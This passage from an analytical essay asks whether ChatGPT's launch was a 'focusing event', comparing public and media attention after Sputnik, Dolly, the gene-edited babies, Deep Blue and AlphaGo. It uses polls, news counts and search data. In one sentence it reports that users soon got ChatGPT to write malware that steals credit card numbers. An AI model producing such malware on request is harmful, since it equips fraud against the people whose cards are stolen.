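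Even at its peak in 2000, coverage of modified crops was light. Nisbet and Huge counted 155 articles on the subject that year, compared with 403 on nuclear energy, 774 on Elián González (a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute) and more than 1,000 on the presidential election. The newspapers ran eight front-page articles on modified crops. Polls found that the American public remained largely unconcerned, and American regulation hardly changed.

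Nisbet and Huge blame this partly on who covered the story. Political and general reporters wrote 12 percent of the articles in 2000–2002, while business writers wrote 32 percent. In 2001, political and general reporters wrote a quarter of the same newspapers' nearly 500 articles on stem cell research. The causation could run the other way, because editors may send political reporters only to subjects politicians are already fighting over. Timing also hurt StarLink's chances of drawing attention, because the story broke seven weeks before an election whose result depended on a recount in Florida.

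One comparison in the paper suggests that a technology can become news without a scare. The Human Genome Project, an effort to read all of a human being's genetic code, drew 324 articles in 2000, about twice as many as genetically modified crops in their peak year. The main event was a White House press conference at which Bill Clinton and Tony Blair announced that two rival teams had nearly finished. Reporters had been covering the project as a race, with personalities and a finish line. Coverage then fell to about 80 articles by 2004, although the research continued and most of the questions about its use remained open. A contest seems able to draw some of the attention that damage draws in a disaster, and two of the best-known technological shocks, Sputnik and AlphaGo, were also contests.

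### Sputnik, in the newspapers and in the polls

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The usual story is that Americans panicked. *Life* magazine printed "The Case for Being Panicky", according to American Heritage. But President Eisenhower told sceptical reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

At a seminar in Washington a year later, the social psychologist Donald Michael compared the alarm with surveys from the time. The seminar's record, *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), begins with two newspapers from the morning after the launch. The *New York Times* ran an unusual three-row headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* put a short article on page three. Michael thought most Americans' reaction was closer to the *Sentinel*'s.

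Opinion Research Corporation found that 13 percent of its sample thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind. Another 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level. In Gallup's sample from Washington and Chicago, half saw a blow to American prestige, and 60 percent expected the next great advance to be American. In Minnesota, 65 percent believed that the country could launch a satellite within 30 days, but it took nearly four months.

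People did not learn much either. A survey in Baltimore found that 60 percent had heard of earth satellites and about 17 percent had a realistic idea of what they were, and Michael reported that these figures hardly changed after the launch. It is hard to believe that awareness barely rose with Sputnik on so many front pages, but quite plausible that understanding did not.

These polls are good evidence against a panic but weaker evidence that people did not care, since about half of the Opinion Research sample admitted that their country was behind. They also mostly concern the first Sputnik. A second went up in November with a dog on board, and in December an American rocket carrying a satellite exploded on the launch pad.

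*The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears* draws on a different kind of source, letters that worried Americans wrote to the press. These letters show what the fear was like and how often it rested on misunderstandings, but they are a poor measure of how common it was, because people who are calm about a satellite seldom write to a newspaper. Raymond Bauer, the other speaker at the 1958 seminar, had an example of this problem from trade policy. About 90 percent of the mail reaching Congress favoured protecting American firms from imports, while polls found that a majority supported the act that lowered tariffs.

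Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where leaders read alarming headlines and assumed that the public was equally alarmed. Congress responded in 1958 by creating NASA, the civilian space agency, and passing a law to fund education in science, mathematics and languages. Officials also had their own reasons to worry, since a rocket that could lift a satellite could perhaps also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. But if Michael was right, the media agenda moved the policy agenda while the public agenda moved much less, and a poll of public concern would have been a poor predictor of government action.

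### Dolly and the quick official response

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in July 1996 at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh. The institute kept her secret while *Nature* prepared the paper, so she drew attention only when the news broke, seven months after her birth. *Dolly, Dr. Seed, and Five Issues that Need Study*, from the US National Association of Science Writers, recounts how Robin McKie of the *Observer* published the story on 23 February 1997, five days ahead of the journal. Reuters, the Associated Press, CNN and the BBC then carried it around the world almost at once.

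Governments reacted faster than they had to most accidents. On 24 February, President Clinton asked his bioethics commission for a report within 90 days, and on 4 March, nine days after the *Observer* story, he barred federal funding for cloning human beings. According to Mental Floss' *Dollymania*, a Vatican newspaper urged governments to ban human cloning, and the World Health Organization called it "ethically unacceptable". Clinton could act this quickly partly because a president can order a report or withhold funds without Congress, which debated a general ban on human cloning for years and never passed one.

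Officials were responding to a possibility, since Dolly had harmed nobody and no one had cloned a person. Hyde (2006), in *News Coverage of Genetic Cloning*, examined three newspapers and three online news sources from 1996 to 1999 and described this kind of science journalism as "future-oriented speculation". Birkland's definition covers such possible harm.

*Cloning* (2001), an essay based on coverage in leading American newspapers, describes Dolly's fame as momentary and finds little lasting effect on opinion or policy. It argues that Dolly mainly changed the debate about biotechnology, which now openly included ethics. Nisbet and Huge's data support the claim that attention faded. In 2000 the *Times* and the *Post* together published only 32 articles on animal or human cloning, though a count three years later does not show whether interest collapsed within weeks or declined slowly.

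The claim about ethics has less support, at least for crops. Nisbet and Huge scored each theme in an article from 0 (absent) to 2 (main focus). The average score for ethics was close to zero in the early 1980s and rose later, but it peaked at only 0.38, in 2003–2004. Dolly may have changed how journalists wrote about cloning and human genetics without much changing how they wrote about crops.

### The gene-edited babies

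Researchers can use social media to measure how attention rises and falls from day to day. On 25 November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in a YouTube video that his team had helped produce the first babies with edited genes, twin girls. He had used CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, on the embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* had just revealed the trial, and an international meeting on human gene editing was about to open in Hong Kong.

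In *Assessing Public Opinion on CRISPR-Cas9*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2020) analysed 1.3 million English-language tweets that mentioned CRISPR between January 2013 and May 2019. They trained a language model on tweets that paid workers had labelled as positive, neutral or negative, then used it to classify the rest. In the later years there were ordinarily about 1,000 tweets a day, with peaks of roughly 6,000, and the announcement brought the highest activity they recorded. Because these figures are seven-day averages, the busiest single day was probably much higher.

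Good news about CRISPR had also produced peaks in activity, first in November 2016, when Chinese scientists first used the method in a human patient, and again when researchers reported correcting a mutation in embryos. Neither event made the tone more negative. The first heavily discussed peak to do so came in July 2018, after a study warned of serious side effects. The announcement about the twins made the tone sharply negative, and it reached its lowest point three months later, when people began sharing an old story about researchers who had hidden a computer virus in DNA. Twitter users had found the same story much less sinister in 2017. Müller and colleagues take this as a sign that the events in between had affected how people read it, which is reasonable, although different people may have been tweeting by then. Their tone labels are also less certain than their counts, because the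 workers often disagreed about whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the model was least accurate on negative tweets.

*Comparison of public discussions of gene editing on social media* (Ji, Robbins and colleagues, 2022) looks more closely at the two months on either side of the announcement. It draws on 57,525 tweets and 11,244 posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. On both platforms, most of the posts came in the ten days from 26 November to 5 December. Discussion peaked on 26 November on Twitter and 27 November on Weibo, then fell rapidly.

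A little interest remained on Twitter, where people had been discussing gene editing before the announcement and continued afterwards. Weibo users had hardly mentioned it before and soon stopped, but they took it up again in January 2019, when Chinese authorities published the results of their investigation into He. So official action can renew attention as well as respond to it. Weibo may have removed posts to comply with Chinese rules, so its figures are uncertain.

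### Chess, Go and the news about AI

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. If such a victory drew attention as a disaster does, news coverage of artificial intelligence should have jumped that year and perhaps stayed higher afterwards.

Fast and Horvitz (2016) provide a way to check this in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They searched more than three million *New York Times* articles, published from January 1986 to mid-2016, for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated each of the roughly 8,000 paragraphs for relevance and optimism. For each year, Fast and Horvitz divided the number of relevant articles by the total the newspaper published to get the share devoted to AI.

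That share fell after 1987, when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. The steep rise began only in late 2009, twelve years after Deep Blue. Fast and Horvitz do not know what caused it. They mention the revival of neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, and a front-page story about a meeting of researchers who discussed the risks, but no event comparable to a world champion's defeat. Optimistic coverage was two to three times as common as pessimistic coverage throughout, though the share of AI articles that mentioned the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years.

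The study's keywords do show some sign of Deep Blue. "Chess" was one of the keywords most closely associated with AI articles between 1995 and 1999, and had not been before. This is slight evidence, since a listed keyword needed to apply to only two AI articles. The match may well have caused a few weeks of heavy coverage, which yearly figures would hide, and the search would have missed any report that described Deep Blue only as a computer. But the data suggest that the match did not start a lasting increase in news about AI.

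The next famous match came too late for Fast and Horvitz to follow its effects. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go in Seoul. Lynn, a University of British Columbia scholar writing during the match, noted that leading professionals, including Lee, had expected an overwhelming human victory. Koreans came to call the result the "AlphaGo shock". Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced about $860 million of investment in AI by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her as calling the country "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI in time.

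The Korean surge is less well measured than its reputation suggests. Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, writes of "huge and unprecedented interest". Choi and Cho (2024), in *Frame Analysis of News Reports on AI*, call the match the decisive moment for AI in South Korea, but their news sample begins in November 2022, years after the match. *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles* (2017) counts 525 articles in two national newspapers between January 2016 and June 2017, about 29 a month. Only two months of that period came before the match, so one cannot tell from the total how much coverage increased. The president's announcement is stronger evidence that the match reached the policy agenda than any of these sources is that it drew the public's attention.

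### Surprise, harm, use and decline

| Event | Surprise | Harm | Could the public try it? | How attention fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | About half of Americans, in a Gallup poll | None, but fear of missiles | No | No comparable count |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | The result, since the date was public | None | Not Deep Blue, though home chess programs existed | No lasting rise in yearly AI coverage |
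| Dolly, 1997 | Strong, after months of secrecy | None, but fear of human cloning | No | 32 newspaper articles on cloning in 2000 |
| StarLink, 2000 | Strong for food companies and shoppers | Possible allergic reactions | People ate it unknowingly | Yearly articles on modified crops halved by 2003–2004 |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Strong, even among scientists | Unknown risks to two children | No | Most posts within ten days |
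| AlphaGo, 2016 | The result, since the date was public | None | Not at the time | No count with an adequate earlier baseline |

An event can surprise people even when it has been announced. Both superpowers had said that they would launch satellites during the scientific year that began in July 1957, and anyone could look up when Lee Sedol would play. But people did not expect the Soviet Union to be first, or Lee to lose. Birkland's definition, written with earthquakes in mind, covers events whose time and place surprise the public. For a breakthrough, it seems more useful to consider whether the result was a surprise.

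None of these events caused visible damage like that of a tanker spill. The response was strongest where people could imagine a specific harm, such as a missile or a cloned child, or had a side to support. The approvals of genetically modified food in the 1990s offered neither, which shows that a technology can be important, new and on sale without becoming an issue. However, the cases come from different countries and decades, and scholars chose to study most of them because they were already famous. Birkland warned about the same bias in the study of disasters.

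The speed of decline is harder to compare, because one researcher counted tweets by the day and another counted newspaper articles by the year. A fall that takes a week on Twitter may not appear in a yearly total. Still, attention to the gene-edited babies faded at least as quickly as it does after most disasters, while coverage of the genome took four years to fall by three quarters.

The public could not use any of these breakthroughs when the news came. Ordinary people could not launch a satellite. The University of Edinburgh's *Dollymania* (2013) recounts that a few people asked Dolly's creators to resurrect relatives and pets, and had to be turned down. But people do not always notice a technology they can use. According to Nisbet and Huge, at least 60 percent of processed foods in the United States contained genetically modified plants by 2000, and most shoppers paid no attention.

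Go offers a hint of what happens when people can knowingly use a technology. In the years after the match, programs at least as strong as AlphaGo became available to ordinary players. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026) measures the share of sentences in a South Korean Go channel's commentary that openly mentioned AI. It was practically zero before AlphaGo, then 0.38 percent, 1.35 percent and 2.63 percent in three successive later periods. This is a small community with an unusual interest in the subject, and the channel's commentary is only a sample. But attention grew for years as the technology became part of the game, the reverse of the pattern on Twitter after the gene-edited babies. ChatGPT, unlike AlphaGo in 2016, was open to the public on the day it became news.

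## Does a planned product launch count as a focusing event?

OpenAI put ChatGPT on a public web page on 30 November 2022 and announced it in a post on its website. OpenAI (2022) called the release a "research preview", made it free during the preview, and asked for feedback to help it learn the system's strengths and weaknesses. Weights & Biases' *ChatGPT OpenAI's Newest AI Model Engages In Intelligent Dialogue* reported at the time that anyone with an OpenAI account could try it.

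Most of the post was technical. ChatGPT was a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow written instructions. It came from GPT-3.5, a family of language models that had finished training early that year. To make the chatbot, trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They also ranked several of the model's replies from best to worst, and OpenAI adjusted the model towards the kind they preferred. The post ended with a list of remaining faults. ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, guessed what an unclear question meant instead of asking, and sometimes followed harmful instructions. Users who sent feedback could enter a contest for up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's paid services.

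Unlike a disaster, ChatGPT's launch was deliberate. How much this difference matters depends partly on how much OpenAI planned, and its staff have since described the preparations in some detail.

### Ten days of preparation

The team disagreed about when to launch. According to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), GPT-4, a more capable model, was already in development, so waiting for it would have made sense. Some also wanted a more polished product because they had seen other companies' chatbots fail. Others worried that a competitor would launch first. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, settled the matter by siding with the chief executive, Sam Altman, who favoured an early release.

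The launch came ten days after that decision, according to Rachitsky's *Inside ChatGPT*. On a podcast from OpenAI (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that the product was going to be called "Chat with GPT-3.5" until about the day before the launch. The team left out conversation history, although it expected people to want it. Mark Chen, now the chief research officer, remembered that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. The staff were still debating that night whether to release it.

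### The launch against Birkland's criteria

The launch was sudden for officials, reporters and the public, who, unlike OpenAI, did not know the date in advance. Birkland cautions that technological changes "may seem sharp and sudden" but tend to build over time. ChatGPT is a good example, since GPT-3 had appeared in 2020 and developers had been able to build GPT-3.5 models into their own software for months. This buildup is a weak objection to calling the launch a focusing event, because only the moment when officials and the public find out has to be sudden. Strain also builds along a geological fault for decades before an earthquake.

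Officials and the public also learned of the launch at about the same time, which is the condition it meets best. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported, in a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, that many OpenAI employees who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realise the launch had happened. Officials can therefore hardly have had the head start they had with COVID-19.

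Whether the launch was rare depends on the comparison. Technology companies release products all the time, and several had tried general-purpose chatbots before. Releases that a large public takes up within days are very rare, but rapid uptake is part of the reaction, which Birkland excludes from his definition. A fairer comparison would be with free public releases of general-purpose chatbots by leading AI companies. There had been few of these by 2022, though there have been many more since.

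The launch meets the harm criterion less clearly, because it injured nobody and caused no visible damage. But Birkland also accepts possible harm, and there was some evidence of that. OpenAI had warned of false answers, bias and harmful instructions, and *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) reports that within weeks users had got ChatGPT to write malware that steals credit card numbers. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that GPT-3.5 also produced all the unwanted outputs her colleagues found before release. So the launch made these risks visible to the public more than it created them, which is enough to meet the definition.

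The test is very lenient, though, since almost any new medicine or vehicle could also do harm. Birkland expects an event to gain attention when people can readily argue that it "reveals something bad". People could argue just as readily that ChatGPT's launch had revealed something good, whereas after a tanker spill everyone agrees that the oil in the water is bad and argues about who caused it. Three Mile Island is the accident most like ChatGPT's launch in this respect, because the nuclear industry could claim it as a success.

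The launch fails the condition about place if place means geography, because people could open the page from many countries at once. Birkland also allows "place" to mean an organisation, which could be OpenAI here, but he has in mind crises such as scandals, which arise inside an organisation and usually affect it first. His alternative, a community of interest, fits a little better. Programmers, teachers and people who write for a living all had something at stake, but they do not form a very definite community. The pandemic presented much the same difficulty.

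In the 2019 paper, Birkland adds that a focusing event lies outside the control of the major actors in its field, meaning that none of them can gain a strategic advantage by planning it in advance, as the organisers of a protest rally can. OpenAI was plainly a major actor in AI, and it chose what to release, when, and how to describe it. The launch could still qualify despite this control, because the condition concerns strategic advantage, and a company that sets the date of a release does not necessarily control how many people notice. If OpenAI expected a small audience, it had planned a product test and had about as little control over the surge of attention as anyone else.

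### Was the launch staged?

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, use a wider definition, in which a focusing event may be "sudden or staged". They study how societies work out what a technology means. AI is abstract for most people, who in 2022 had seldom knowingly used it, so large numbers of people rarely discussed it at once. An impressive demonstration can prompt such discussion as well as an accident can, so for this purpose it matters little whether anyone planned the event or whether it did damage.

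They cite Birkland's work from the 1990s to support a list that includes press conferences and product launches alongside accidents, but his work supports it poorly because he firmly excludes planned occasions. Their definition doesn't depend on his, and it lets researchers compare a launch with a reactor accident or a Go match. But the politics of these events may differ a good deal, because a company can prepare its message before a launch but not before a tanker leak.

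Rauchfleisch and colleagues go further and call the launch a media event. The term comes from a 1992 book by the communication scholars Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz about occasions such as royal weddings and the moon landing, which organisers plan in advance and broadcasters show live to a huge audience. A media event in this sense is a highly visible occasion staged to gather public attention. Rauchfleisch and colleagues compare product launches with Steve Jobs's presentations for Apple, and describe ChatGPT's launch as "a ritualized moment of publicity", with coordinated announcements and an invitation to the public to take part.

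Most of what is known about the launch contradicts the claim that it was staged. Heaven writes that OpenAI released ChatGPT "with zero fanfare". Some staff who knew of the launch bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president soon announced that a million people had used it in five days. Turley recalled assuming on the first day that the dashboard was broken. On the second, he thought Japanese Reddit users had discovered ChatGPT and that it might be a local phenomenon, and on the third he was sure interest would die off. Weeks later, at the company's Christmas party, Altman still expected interest to die down, according to the podcast's host, Andrew Mayne, who was there.

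These are mostly the memories of current and former employees, who might well exaggerate their surprise because an accidental triumph makes a flattering story. But Hao and Warzel learned of the bets through their own reporting, and a company planning a spectacle would presumably have arranged for enough computers. OpenAI ran out of processors and database connections, and ChatGPT was down so often that the staff put up a page with a humorous poem about the outage.

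OpenAI did care about attention. The announcement told readers to "try it now", Altman tweeted about the launch, and a private trial had given the team some confidence that people would enjoy the product. OpenAI seems to have invited the public in without expecting a crowd. Rauchfleisch and colleagues are more convincing about what users did next. People tried ChatGPT, posted its clever and foolish answers, and argued about them, which made the launch a shared occasion without anyone having to stage it. "Media event" therefore describes the result better than the plan, though Dayan and Katz considered the plan an essential part of a media event.

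The claim that OpenAI staged the launch is weak, which strengthens the case for calling it a focusing event. The less OpenAI planned for mass attention, the closer the launch comes to meeting Birkland's condition about control. This matters little under the wider definition, which covers both staged and unstaged events.

### ChatGPT as a symbol

Kingdon's "powerful symbol" may suit a technology better than the disaster category does. His example is the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to produce cross-sections of the body. It did not have to hurt anyone to become part of the debate about health costs. The impressive, expensive machine reinforced the concern of people already worried about those costs by giving them a concrete example.

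Much of this applies to ChatGPT. Researchers and writers had discussed AI for decades, but most people had no familiar example of it. The underlying models had improved while few people outside the field were paying attention. ChatGPT let anyone see that progress, and people soon used its name as shorthand for AI in general.

The comparison is less convincing on timing. Scanners spread through hospitals over several years, and few people could say when they began to stand for rising costs, whereas ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. If ChatGPT only reinforced something already taking place, attention to AI should have been rising well before that date. If attention was flat until then and jumped that day, the launch did more than a symbol does in Kingdon's account.

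Birkland drops symbols mainly because they have no definite time and place. That objection has less force against ChatGPT than against the scanner, because ChatGPT has a release date and a researcher can compare attention before and after it. Birkland also argues that large events can turn into symbols. People came to use Hurricane Katrina's name, for example, to stand for much more than a storm, and advocates could then give it whatever meaning suited their aims. ChatGPT probably fits this sequence better than it fits either category alone, since it began as an event with a date and people quickly made it a symbol. Unlike Katrina, it did not begin with a disaster that everyone deplored, so people had even more room to disagree about what it meant.

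On a strict reading, the launch is not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it had no definite location, a major actor arranged it, and the harm was only possible. It does fit Kingdon's broader definition. The choice of definition affects what to expect afterwards. Advocates can present a disaster as a policy failure, but in 2022 there was hardly any policy on chatbots that could have failed. Attention might therefore grow as fast as it does after a disaster, while officials have much less idea of what to do.

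### Why ChatGPT and not an earlier system?

OpenAI's staff could not explain the reaction, because so little of the technology was new. Three months after the launch, Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making AI do what its users want, told Heaven, "Honestly, we don't understand. We don't know." Leike said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, and Schulman said ChatGPT scored similarly to them on standard tests.

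Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest three reasons why ChatGPT drew more discussion than earlier systems such as DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Far more jobs involve writing than making pictures. They also argue that people find it harder to recognise machine-written text than machine-made images. Finally, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave the chatbot legitimacy and put its abilities into widely used products.

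The two reasons about text may explain the difference from DALL-E, but not the difference from GPT-3, which also wrote text for almost any purpose. Microsoft's role can hardly explain the attention ChatGPT drew in its first week, because Microsoft signed its multibillion-dollar deal with OpenAI only after the launch, in January 2023, and released its Bing chatbot later still. The partnership may well have helped to keep attention high, since by the end of that month Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* credited "billions from Microsoft" in its headline. But Microsoft was already supporting OpenAI before the launch, including by providing the computers used to train GPT-3.5, and that support had not made earlier models famous.

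Heaven's interviews suggest another explanation, that ChatGPT was easier to use than OpenAI's earlier language models, which were aimed at software developers rather than the public. Getting a good answer from those models often took some skill in wording the request. With ChatGPT, a person could ask an ordinary question, see what was wrong with the reply and ask again. Schulman thought it also understood more easily what people wanted. This was partly because the model itself had improved. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, said the conversational training data had a large effect, so the launch was not a test of the same model with a new web page.

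Free access and sharing probably worked together. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT. Someone who saw one could try a question and post the answer within minutes, where other people would see it. A waiting list would have interrupted this. Turley's interview with Rachitsky includes the lack of one among the "accidental decisions" that shaped the product's history. But sharing alone cannot explain the attention, because DALL-E's pictures were at least as easy to post.

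OpenAI also had little competition from the best-known laboratories. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, DeepMind had built a chatbot called Sparrow but withheld it over safety concerns, and Google offered its LaMDA model only in a test environment.

The table compares ChatGPT with three things that OpenAI had shown or released before it, none of which had a comparable effect.

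| System | Wrote text | Held a conversation | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for developers | Yes | Not designed to | Yes, but a paid service for programmers |
| DALL-E 2 | No | No | From September 2022, with a limited free allowance |
| Chatbot shown at Microsoft Build, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes, free |

Months before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers, and techyes reports that it generated "virtually no buzz". The demonstration had a stage and Microsoft's backing, but the public could not use the chatbot. This counts against the idea that publicity or a powerful partner was enough to draw public attention, though an audience of developers is not the general public and the chatbot may have been worse than ChatGPT.

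The three features in the table are not enough to make a system popular. Meta's BlenderBot 3, a free chatbot opened to Americans in August 2022, had all three but was far less popular than ChatGPT. The quality of the answers presumably mattered as well.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues offered their three reasons as likely ones but did not test them. They could not have tested them with their data, which consist of tweets about ChatGPT from its launch to 1 February 2023 and include nothing on the reception of DALL-E or GPT-3. The explanations from OpenAI's staff are informed guesses. A proper test would need daily counts of attention for a few dozen comparable releases, with the features of each recorded beforehand, but AI companies had not made that many releases by the end of 2022.

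## How much did attention grow after the launch, and how fast did it spread?

Popular news sites published about six times as many articles on AI in the six months after ChatGPT's launch as in the six months before. Within two months, searches for "ChatGPT" went from almost none to hundreds of millions a month. It is hard to say how much of this growth the launch caused, because Microsoft, Google and OpenAI made announcements early in 2023 that also drew a great deal of attention.

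### News coverage before and after

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage of AI before and after the launch in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. Most earlier research on AI in the news had relied on the *New York Times* and similar papers, which many people do not pay to read. They instead chose 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, eight American, five British and five Indian, and used Google to search each one for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning". The searches covered 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 and returned 15,539 articles. After they removed duplicates, articles in other languages and articles whose text did not mention AI, 5,846 remained.

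The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, a little over sixfold. The study's abstract reports a tenfold rise, which the averages do not support. Coverage did grow roughly tenfold at the five Indian sites, which had published little on AI before. It grew more than sixfold at Forbes, which had covered AI the most, and only about threefold at BuzzFeed.

ChatGPT accounts for only part of the new coverage. At most of the sites, between half and three quarters of the AI articles after the launch mentioned ChatGPT. If that holds for the whole sample, about 200 to 400 AI articles a month did not mention it, more than the 132 a month that the same sites published on all AI topics before the launch. Many of these articles may have been about rival chatbots, but interest in AI seems to have risen more generally.

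The way Ryazanov and colleagues collected their articles may exaggerate the rise. They acknowledge signs that Google favours recent pages, though they doubt that this seriously distorts the sample. They ran 54 searches, one for each keyword on each site, which returned fewer than 300 articles each on average. That is not many for a year of a site like CNN, and if Google listed recent articles first, the missing ones would mostly be old. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the sample date from before the launch. That seems suspiciously low, because a Google engineer's claim that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient had made headlines around the world in June 2022. However, a preference for recent pages should produce a gradual rise over the whole year, and the count instead rises sharply around the end of November. The timing of the change is therefore fairly safe, but the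 sixfold figure may be too high.

The content of the articles also changed. Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and warnings became three times as common relative to all other labels. Two people then read 200 of the danger-related sentences from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 and 31 percent of the sentences from before the launch, and in 64 and 67.5 percent of those from after it. In the rest, AI either had no clear connection with the danger or helped against it. Much of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud, and much from vague references to "AI risks."

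For news readers, the growth in coverage mattered more than the change in emphasis. Multiplying the shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 articles a month with danger-related language before the launch and about 377 after it. If the share had stayed the same, there would still have been about 317 a month after the launch.

Experts and leaders also seem to have become more prominent. Labels for someone making a statement rose from 2.5 to 3.5 percent of all labels, and labels for leadership, which mostly marked chief executives and politicians, rose from 0.6 to 1.1 percent. This is indirect evidence that journalists quoted experts more, because the researchers did not record who was speaking, and some of the speakers were chatbots. The second period includes the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey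 Hinton's warnings in May. Both put well-known people into stories about danger, so the launch may have contributed to this shift only indirectly. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause.

### Was attention already rising?

Attention to AI was already rising somewhat before the launch. Ryazanov and colleagues describe coverage before the launch as historically high, and most of the earlier research they review finds a large increase beginning between 2014 and 2016. Image generators also drew a smaller wave of attention in the summer of 2022, when DALL-E 2 and Midjourney opened to more users. The sample contains 190 sentences from before the launch that described AI as if it could think or speak. More than a fifth of them repeated one news cliché, in which a program shows what a celebrity will look like in old age.

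The period before the launch already included the effect of other releases, so a comparison with a quieter year would probably show a larger rise. But those releases don't explain why coverage jumped around the end of November, so the launch was more than a symbol in Kingdon's sense, even though there was already some attention before it.

### What people searched for

Search data can show daily changes in public interest, while a poll shows only what people thought in the week it took place. In *Over 840 Million Searches for “ChatGPT” In January*, Datos, a company that sells web browsing data, estimates that people in the United States and Europe searched Google and Bing for "ChatGPT" about 30,000 times in the month before the launch, nearly 250 million times in December, and over 840 million times in January.

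Datos reports this as an increase of more than two million percent, but that figure means very little because OpenAI settled on the name only about a day before the launch, so hardly anyone can have searched for it earlier. The 30,000 searches are probably either from launch day or errors in the estimate. The rise from December to January is more informative because the name was well known by then, and searches still more than tripled.

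Searches for OpenAI are a better guide to growth, since the company had existed for seven years by the launch. Datos puts them at 11 million in the month before the launch and 166 million in January, about 15 times as many. Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, found the same increase in American searches using Google Trends, a public tool that shows the relative popularity of search terms.

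Since Google Trends does not publish the number of searches, Stewart, writing for the research group AI Impacts, compared ChatGPT with familiar subjects. From its launch to late February 2023, Americans searched for it more than for Taylor Swift, but only about a third as often as for Wordle, an online word game that was well past its peak. For most of the previous decade, people worldwide had searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. By February 2023, they were searching for it about as often as for birds, and roughly three times as often as when OpenAI announced the DALL-E 2 beta less than a year earlier. Some of that growth may have come before ChatGPT.

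Ryazanov and colleagues also looked at Google Trends and write that public interest in AI rose by several orders of magnitude. That can be true of the word "ChatGPT", but a tripling is less than one order of magnitude. Interest also did not spread evenly across AI topics. Searches about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, had been rising for two years, and Stewart could not tell whether the launch had affected them.

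Even hundreds of millions of searches for ChatGPT were a small share of all searches. *The Emerging AI Divide in the United States* (Daepp and Counts, 2024) analysed billions of American Bing searches made between December 2022 and May 2023. The median rate was about 6.2 searches for ChatGPT in every 10,000. The rate was highest on the West Coast and stayed low along the Gulf Coast and in Appalachia, although it rose there too. The median was 7.7 per 10,000 in the tenth of counties with the most college graduates and 2.8 in the tenth with the fewest.

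Searches measure use as well as curiosity. Many people reach a website by searching for its name, so a student who opened ChatGPT this way every evening would add about thirty searches a month without becoming more curious about it. This probably affects the January figures more than those for the first week of December, when nearly everyone was new to ChatGPT.

### From the December peak to GPT-4

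The GDELT Project monitors online news around the world. Its *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* shows the order in which attention grew, which six-month averages hide. News mentions of ChatGPT began on the day of the launch, rose sharply from 4 December and peaked on 7 December. They then held roughly steady until 4 January, when they began to climb in nearly a straight line. Searches followed almost the same path but without the December peak, so that peak seems to reflect newsrooms' interest more than the public's.

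The lull in between may reflect Christmas and New Year rather than a loss of interest. Many people are away from their computers then, and newspapers publish less, so a steady number of articles may well have been a growing share of the total.

Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, by contrast, reports that online coverage only really picked up in January and February, about two months after the launch. It also reports that television channels began to run stories on chatbots almost every day in early 2023, with the business channel CNBC running the most. The two accounts are compatible, because a sharp rise from nothing can look small on a chart that also includes February. Journalists noticed ChatGPT within a week but took about two months to make it one of their main subjects.

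The January rise began almost three weeks before Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI on 23 January, the event most often used to explain the rise. The end of the holidays and the start of the school term are more likely causes of the early increase. New York City's public schools, for example, blocked ChatGPT in the first week of January, and cheating on essays was easy for reporters to understand and for parents to worry about. The investment also raised the average level of coverage, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT sparks media frenzy similar to Bitcoin in 2021*, which examines the same charts as the journalism review.

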